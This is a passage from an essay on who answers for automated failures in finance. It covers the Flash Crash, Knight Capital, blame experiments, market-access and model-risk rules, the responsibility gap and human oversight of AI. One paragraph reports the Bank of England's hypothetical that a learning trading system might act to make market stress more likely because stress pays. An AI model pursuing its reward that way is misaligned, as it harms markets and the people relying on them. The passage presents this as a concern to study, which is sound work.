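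Sarao served four months in a London jail after his arrest. In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall added a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had confessed at once, had helped them catch other spoofers and had been diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome. Kendall said the case had originally seemed to involve a criminal mastermind, but it turned out to involve a man living in his childhood bedroom among stuffed animals. He had lost more than £40 million to fraudsters, and prosecutors said his only significant purchase was a £5,000 car, according to City A.M.'s *Flash crash trader sentenced to one year’s house arrest*. He also testified against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for him, but Thakkar was acquitted.

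Sarao can look like an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

Sarao had full control over his spoofing. He commissioned the program, decided when to run it and knew the orders were fake, so Elish's term "moral crumple zone" does not describe his conviction. It better describes his reputation, because newspapers still call him the "flash crash trader". He had no say over Waddell & Reed's sale, the stub quotes or the buyers who left during the Flash Crash, and the evidence that his orders caused the fall is weak. His guilty plea covered five years of trading, but most people who know his name connect it with that one afternoon.

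The technician who missed one of Knight's eight servers fits Elish's warning better than the Citigroup trader, who could have cancelled the order. The technician made a mistake but had no control over the missing second check or the lack of an automatic limit. But in both episodes the regulators penalized the firm, which is roughly the opposite of what Elish warns about.

Investigators never found any sign of the trader who supposedly typed "billion" instead of "million" on 6 May 2010.

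### Experiments on blaming machines

Joo ran three online studies in 2022 to test whether people shift blame to a machine more readily when it seems to have a mind (*It's the AI's fault, not mine*). Participants read short stories based on real incidents, such as an AI system that showed violent videos to children, and said how responsible the AI, the company and others were.

In the first study, participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far the AI could plan, feel and so on. In the other two, Joo gave some participants a humanlike AI. One version was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog, and another was called Tony and played the guitar.

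| Study | Participants | How they assigned blame | Effect on the AI's blame | Effect on the company's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | Divided 100% among four parties | 3.8 percentage points more for each extra point of perceived mind | About 3 percentage points less |
| 2 | 163 | Rated each party separately from 1 to 7 | 0.66 points higher | No significant change |
| 3 | 101 | Divided 100% among five parties | Higher by 0.35 standard deviations | Lower by 0.34 standard deviations |

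People blamed the AI somewhat more when it seemed to have a mind. The evidence that this reduces blame for the company is much weaker. In the first and third studies, the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. When participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, the company's blame did not fall. The third study's results also pass the usual threshold for significance only because Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.085 and 0.09, above the customary 0.05. In all three studies, the company got more blame than the AI, whether or not the AI seemed to have a mind.

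Legal scholars also worry that a judge can blame an algorithm for a bad outcome after following its advice, but not after overruling it. Political scientists tested this on 2,765 Americans with a story in which a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation and the man then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

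Participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9% of the full scale. They blamed a judge who had overruled it about 6% more than one who had decided alone. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the effects were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. Some participants apparently felt that the judge should have made the decision personally, though the evidence for this explanation was not very robust.

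Both sets of results suggest that people can blame a machine without blaming the person who relied on it any less.

The survey participants were in a very different position from people who judge banks. They read a paragraph, had nothing at stake and knew for certain what had happened. Jagot had expert witnesses, internal emails and lawyers arguing each side, and Kendall changed her view of Sarao as she learned more about him. Regulators must also find that someone broke a rule, which the surveys did not cover. The results probably apply better to newspaper readers in the first few hours, or perhaps to jurors. Even there, the comparison is loose because the machines and models in finance, such as the Gaussian copula, seldom have personalities, and the most memorable character in these episodes, JPMorgan's London Whale, was a person.

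### Blame as a source of information

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that institutions should not dismiss the blaming of AI as scapegoating, because complaints about a system can help investigators find out what went wrong. They agree that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything and that calling it responsible can shield the people who built or used it.

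One analysis sorts complaints about these systems into three kinds. If people say they don't know how a system works, its makers may have explained it badly. If they say they could not change its decision, someone may have given it too much authority. If they say it should never have been able to do what it did, it may have broken a rule that people care about. Each complaint points to designers, managers or regulators who could have acted differently.

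The idea is sensible but has not been tested. Its main weakness is that people sometimes suspect computers before they know the cause, as journalists did on 6 May 2010. If people would have blamed computers whatever the cause, their complaint is weak evidence of what happened.

Complaints from people who worked with a system every day are more useful, though sometimes because they reveal problems in those people's own workplace. The JPMorgan risk manager who dismissed a loss estimate as "garbage" was blaming a model, but an investigator would have learned more about the office than about the model from that remark.

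## Whom the rules now hold responsible for automated decisions

Since 2010, regulators have tried to decide in advance who is responsible when an automated process goes wrong. An American rule requires brokers to control every order that reaches an exchange under their name. Under guidance for banks, people who did not build a model should check it. European rules require trading firms to test and label their programs and to be able to shut them down. British law makes a named senior manager responsible for each part of a firm. In 2026, American regulators loosened the guidance on models, and British authorities began to cut back the rules for senior managers.

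### The broker answers for every order

Orders reach American exchanges under a broker's identifier. By 2010 many brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds use their identifiers, and some allowed "naked" access, in which orders went straight to the exchange without any check. These brokers might not know what their customers were trading.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that a broker was already legally responsible for all trading under its identifier. The new rule, which the SEC had proposed before the Flash Crash, requires brokers to have the means to control that trading. Automatic checks must block any order that exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. The broker must run these checks itself, with a narrow exception for customers who are also registered brokers. It must review them at least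 once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The SEC gave an example of why the checks have to come before the trade. A faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send out $720 million of orders in two minutes.

Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule, had a signed certificate. The SEC found it inadequate because the chief executive had certified that Knight had processes for complying, not that its controls complied.

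Brokers also choose their own limits. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, found that some had set unreasonable limits or had not documented why their limits were reasonable. Citigroup had a limit for a single stock, but at $2 billion it was far too high to matter.

The rule covers securities but not futures, so it would not have applied to Waddell & Reed's sale of E-minis in 2010. Even a similar rule for futures might not have stopped a sale that the firm intended and could afford.

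In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing a different rule, which restricts trades at prices worse than those displayed on another exchange. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists only "conforming amendments" to the market-access rule, so the broker's main duties under that rule would apparently remain.

### Models and the people who check them

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on how banks should manage their models. It centred on "effective challenge", which means that competent people with no stake in a model's approval should look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get it changed. They should examine the model's assumptions, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

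The model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 did not prevent JPMorgan from hurriedly approving a new value-at-risk model nine months later. The guidance never applied to rating agencies, whose models did far more damage.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance. The new version still covers validation and monitoring, and a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also mentions independent challenge of models. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

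The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out that other AI models are still covered. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

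Supervisors can no longer criticize a bank simply for skipping a check that the guidance recommends, though they can still act against unsafe banking practices under their general powers. There are reasons to loosen the guidance, since a procedure that suits a global bank can waste a small bank's time. But managers are most likely to skip checks when a strict model would cost them money, which is why S&P's managers delayed better models.

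The new definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind it, so it would not cover Knight's order router. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would count, but its known mistake was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and a reviewer who checked only the theory would have missed it.

Britain's PRA published its own principles in 2023 for banks that use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must keep a list of their models, have independent staff validate them and make a senior manager responsible for all of this. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes that general-purpose AI models can become less reliable over time, so validating them once is not enough.

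### Tests, kill switches and labels

Germany's 2013 High-Frequency Trading Act required high-frequency traders to get a licence. It also required firms to label algorithm-generated orders and identify the algorithm behind each one.

Since January 2018, similar rules have applied across the European Union. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it, and someone designated by senior management must approve its launch and any substantial update. The firm must also have a kill switch and monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

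Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, so they applied to Citigroup's London desk in 2022. Its system produced alerts within seconds, but nobody connected them with the bank's own order.

Labels are most useful after an accident. Researchers studying the Flash Crash could have used them to find out which program was behind each trade, but not why it sold.

When EU firms report a trade, they must identify the person or computer algorithm "responsible for the investment decision". An algorithm can be responsible in the sense that it caused the decision, but the firm keeps the legal duties. Still, the wording encourages firms to use the computer as a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum put it, because they can enter a program's identifying code where they once had to enter a trader's name. The approval requirement makes this harder, since somebody had to authorize the program.

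### A manager's name on file

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize the manager, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had originally put the burden of proof on managers but reversed this before the regime began.

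The regime addresses the problem of many hands because it makes the firm decide who is in charge before anything goes wrong. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 move to a new computer system that locked many customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier running the move was ready. But in the Citigroup case the regulators penalized only the bank, although the regime had been in force for six years.

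Firms must also certify each year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. These include people who approve or monitor trading algorithms.

The UK government wants to remove this certification requirement from the law and let regulators decide what should replace it. It also wants firms to be able to appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for their approval. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target of halving the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability.

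Regulators made a first, smaller set of changes in April 2026, most of which took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). They proposed a larger set in October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects these to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms would still have to check that their staff are competent, and senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps.

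The FCA itself warned that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worried that unsuitable people could get senior jobs. None of the October changes is final. The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027, and the bill that would allow the changes was in the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

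### Trading systems that learn their own rules

These rules work best when a person has written the program's instructions. With portfolio insurance, anyone who knew the formula could calculate how much a fund would have to sell after a 10% fall. The developers of a machine-learning system may have to run it to find out what it would do after such a fall.

Borch compared the two kinds of system using 213 interviews with people in automated trading. He looked at "knowledge risk", the harm that can come from using or lacking certain knowledge. He found that some machine-learning systems change this risk, particularly when markets change dramatically, and that firms lack insight into how and why the systems produce their rules.

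He also found that these systems worsen principal-agent problems, which arise when someone delegates decisions to an agent who knows more or wants something different. A fund's owner who doesn't understand a rule that a programmer wrote can ask the programmer to explain it. If the system produced the rule, the programmer may not understand it either, so both rely on a system they can't ask for an explanation.

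Testing can only partly make up for this. Suppose a firm runs a system through 3,000 simulated trading days without a serious failure. If the true chance of failure were 0.1% a day, the chance of such a clean record would still be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At the usual 95% level of confidence, the test can't rule out one failure in 1,000 trading days, or about one every four years. Even this assumes that real markets will resemble the simulated ones, and Borch's interviews suggest that the firms' knowledge is weakest when markets change dramatically.

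Some of these rules work better than others for machine-learning systems. A limit on order size works the same way whether a person or a program produced the order. A kill switch doesn't require anyone to understand the system either, and Tyler Capital used one on a machine-learning system in 2017. Labels and approvals are less reliable if a system keeps learning, because its behaviour can change a lot while its label stays the same. The EU's requirement to approve a "substantial update" is easy to apply when a programmer rewrites the code, but harder when the system changes a little every day.

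Checking a model's assumptions is harder still. A reviewer can examine the training data and the goal the developers set but, unlike with the Gaussian copula, may not find a theory to assess.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument seems to fit these systems. He started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who follows the instructions can rely on that. But a machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what it does. Society would therefore have to give up such machines, which he did not consider realistic, or accept that nobody could be held responsible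 for some of the harm they do.

The usual reply is that someone chose to use the machine. A firm that puts a system it doesn't understand into a market can't predict exactly what harm the system will cause, but it knows that harm may well occur, so it can be blamed for taking the risk. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that the technology itself does not create a gap in responsibility, because people decide how to design such machines and who will be responsible for them.

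The reply is convincing when the risk was unreasonable. If a firm tested its system carefully, set strict limits and still caused a loss that nobody had foreseen, it may not deserve blame. There would then be harm without moral responsibility, as Matthias said. But this also happens with ordinary machines, and strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour, would still compensate the victims.

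Matthias's argument is harder to answer when several firms' systems interact. Each firm may have tested its own system and found it safe, while the harm comes from how the systems respond to one another. Holding the firm that used the system responsible doesn't help much if there are fifty such firms and none could have seen the danger from its own tests. An exchange or a regulator is better placed to see it, as with the ten firms that each sensibly stopped buying.

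### What supervisors say about AI in trading and credit

Supervisors have largely accepted that whoever uses an AI system is responsible for it. FINRA said in December 2025 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). On 24 November 2026 the FCA told firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

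Supervisors are less clear about what a responsible manager has to do. The FCA has long said it will not write special rules for AI, and firms have struggled to work out how the existing rules apply. A parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October, including on governance and accountability. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers still expect penalties and think the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

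The FCA had also commissioned a broader review of AI in consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) described five stages in which people hand over more and more work to AI. The last column below adds rough counterparts from earlier episodes, none of which involved AI of this kind.

| Stage | What the AI does | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a person's tool | A quant valuing a CDO with the copula |
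| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with a person | A fund manager in 1987 who sometimes overrode the model |
| Consultant | Recommends, while a person decides | A JPMorgan manager reading a value-at-risk figure |
| Approver | Prepares actions for a person to authorize | The Citigroup trader at the final prompt |
| Observer | Acts continuously within limits while a person monitors | Knight's staff while the router was trading |

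Mills found that accountability becomes harder to trace as firms move towards the observer stage, especially if models keep changing or come from outside suppliers. No firm asked him to change the principle that senior managers are accountable, but he recommended that the FCA explain what counts as reasonable steps. Since nobody can predict each trade a learning system will make, these steps might include setting limits and testing the kill switch.

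Mills thought the greatest change was at the level of the whole financial system. If many firms rely on similar models, data and suppliers, they may all act the same way or fail at the same time. Critics of value at risk had made the same point about banks.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in April 2025, warning that flaws in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also described a danger specific to systems that learn. A trading system might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then take actions that make such stress more likely, without anyone having intended it. The committee had not observed this. If it happened, regulators would have trouble proving intent, which they had to do in the case of Sarao's fake orders.

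### When human oversight gives cover to a bad system

Many of these policies assume that a person will monitor the system. FINRA called continuous human monitoring of AI outputs essential, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), and suggested that AI agents might also need limits on which systems they can access.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubted that people can do the job of overseeing algorithms. He examined 41 laws and policy documents, 20 of which restrict fully automated decisions. He used "human oversight" to mean only a person assessing each decision as the algorithm makes it, such as a judge who reads an algorithm's risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant.

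Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight required of them, partly because they rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice. Second, the policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong, which creates a moral crumple zone.

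Under Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task and give evidence that the proposed human checks work before using it. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would not allow an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, even with a person in charge.

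Green was writing about governments, but his criticism also applies to Citigroup, which relied on a trader to read 711 warnings. Green's approach would have required the bank to test beforehand whether traders notice a serious warning among hundreds of others. The public review is harder to apply to finance, because a trading firm that published how its algorithm worked would show competitors how to trade against it. A regulator would probably have to review the algorithm in private.

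Lending is closer to the decisions Green studied. European data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A lender might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

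The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened Britain's rules, allowing more decisions without human involvement as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to step in. Green's research gives some support to dropping a human check that doesn't work, but he would want the lender to show first that using its system was justified.

### Does naming someone change what they do?

The Mills Review includes an argument for personal accountability that does not depend on catching each mistake. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a manager who could personally be fined or banned has more reason to slow down. This seems plausible given JPMorgan's losses in 2012, for which most of the managers involved faced no penalty.

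The evidence from finance is mostly opinion. In a PRA survey published in 2020, nearly all the firms that responded said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but they were telling their own regulator about their own conduct. In the government's later consultation, which drew 58 responses, most respondents wanted certification removed from the law and saw no clear evidence that it improved accountability. Many of them were firms that would save money if it were removed. A minority thought certification supported a culture of accountability below the top managers.

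Experiments on automation offer better evidence, though they didn't test bankers. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported on students who did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid too much. In an earlier study of professional pilots, telling them that they were accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

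These studies examine people who directly operate automated systems, but the British regime mainly targets managers who may never do so. A better test would compare banks, which joined the regime in 2016, with firms that joined later. Even then, a researcher would have to separate the regime's effects from those of the many other rules that banks faced after the financial crisis.
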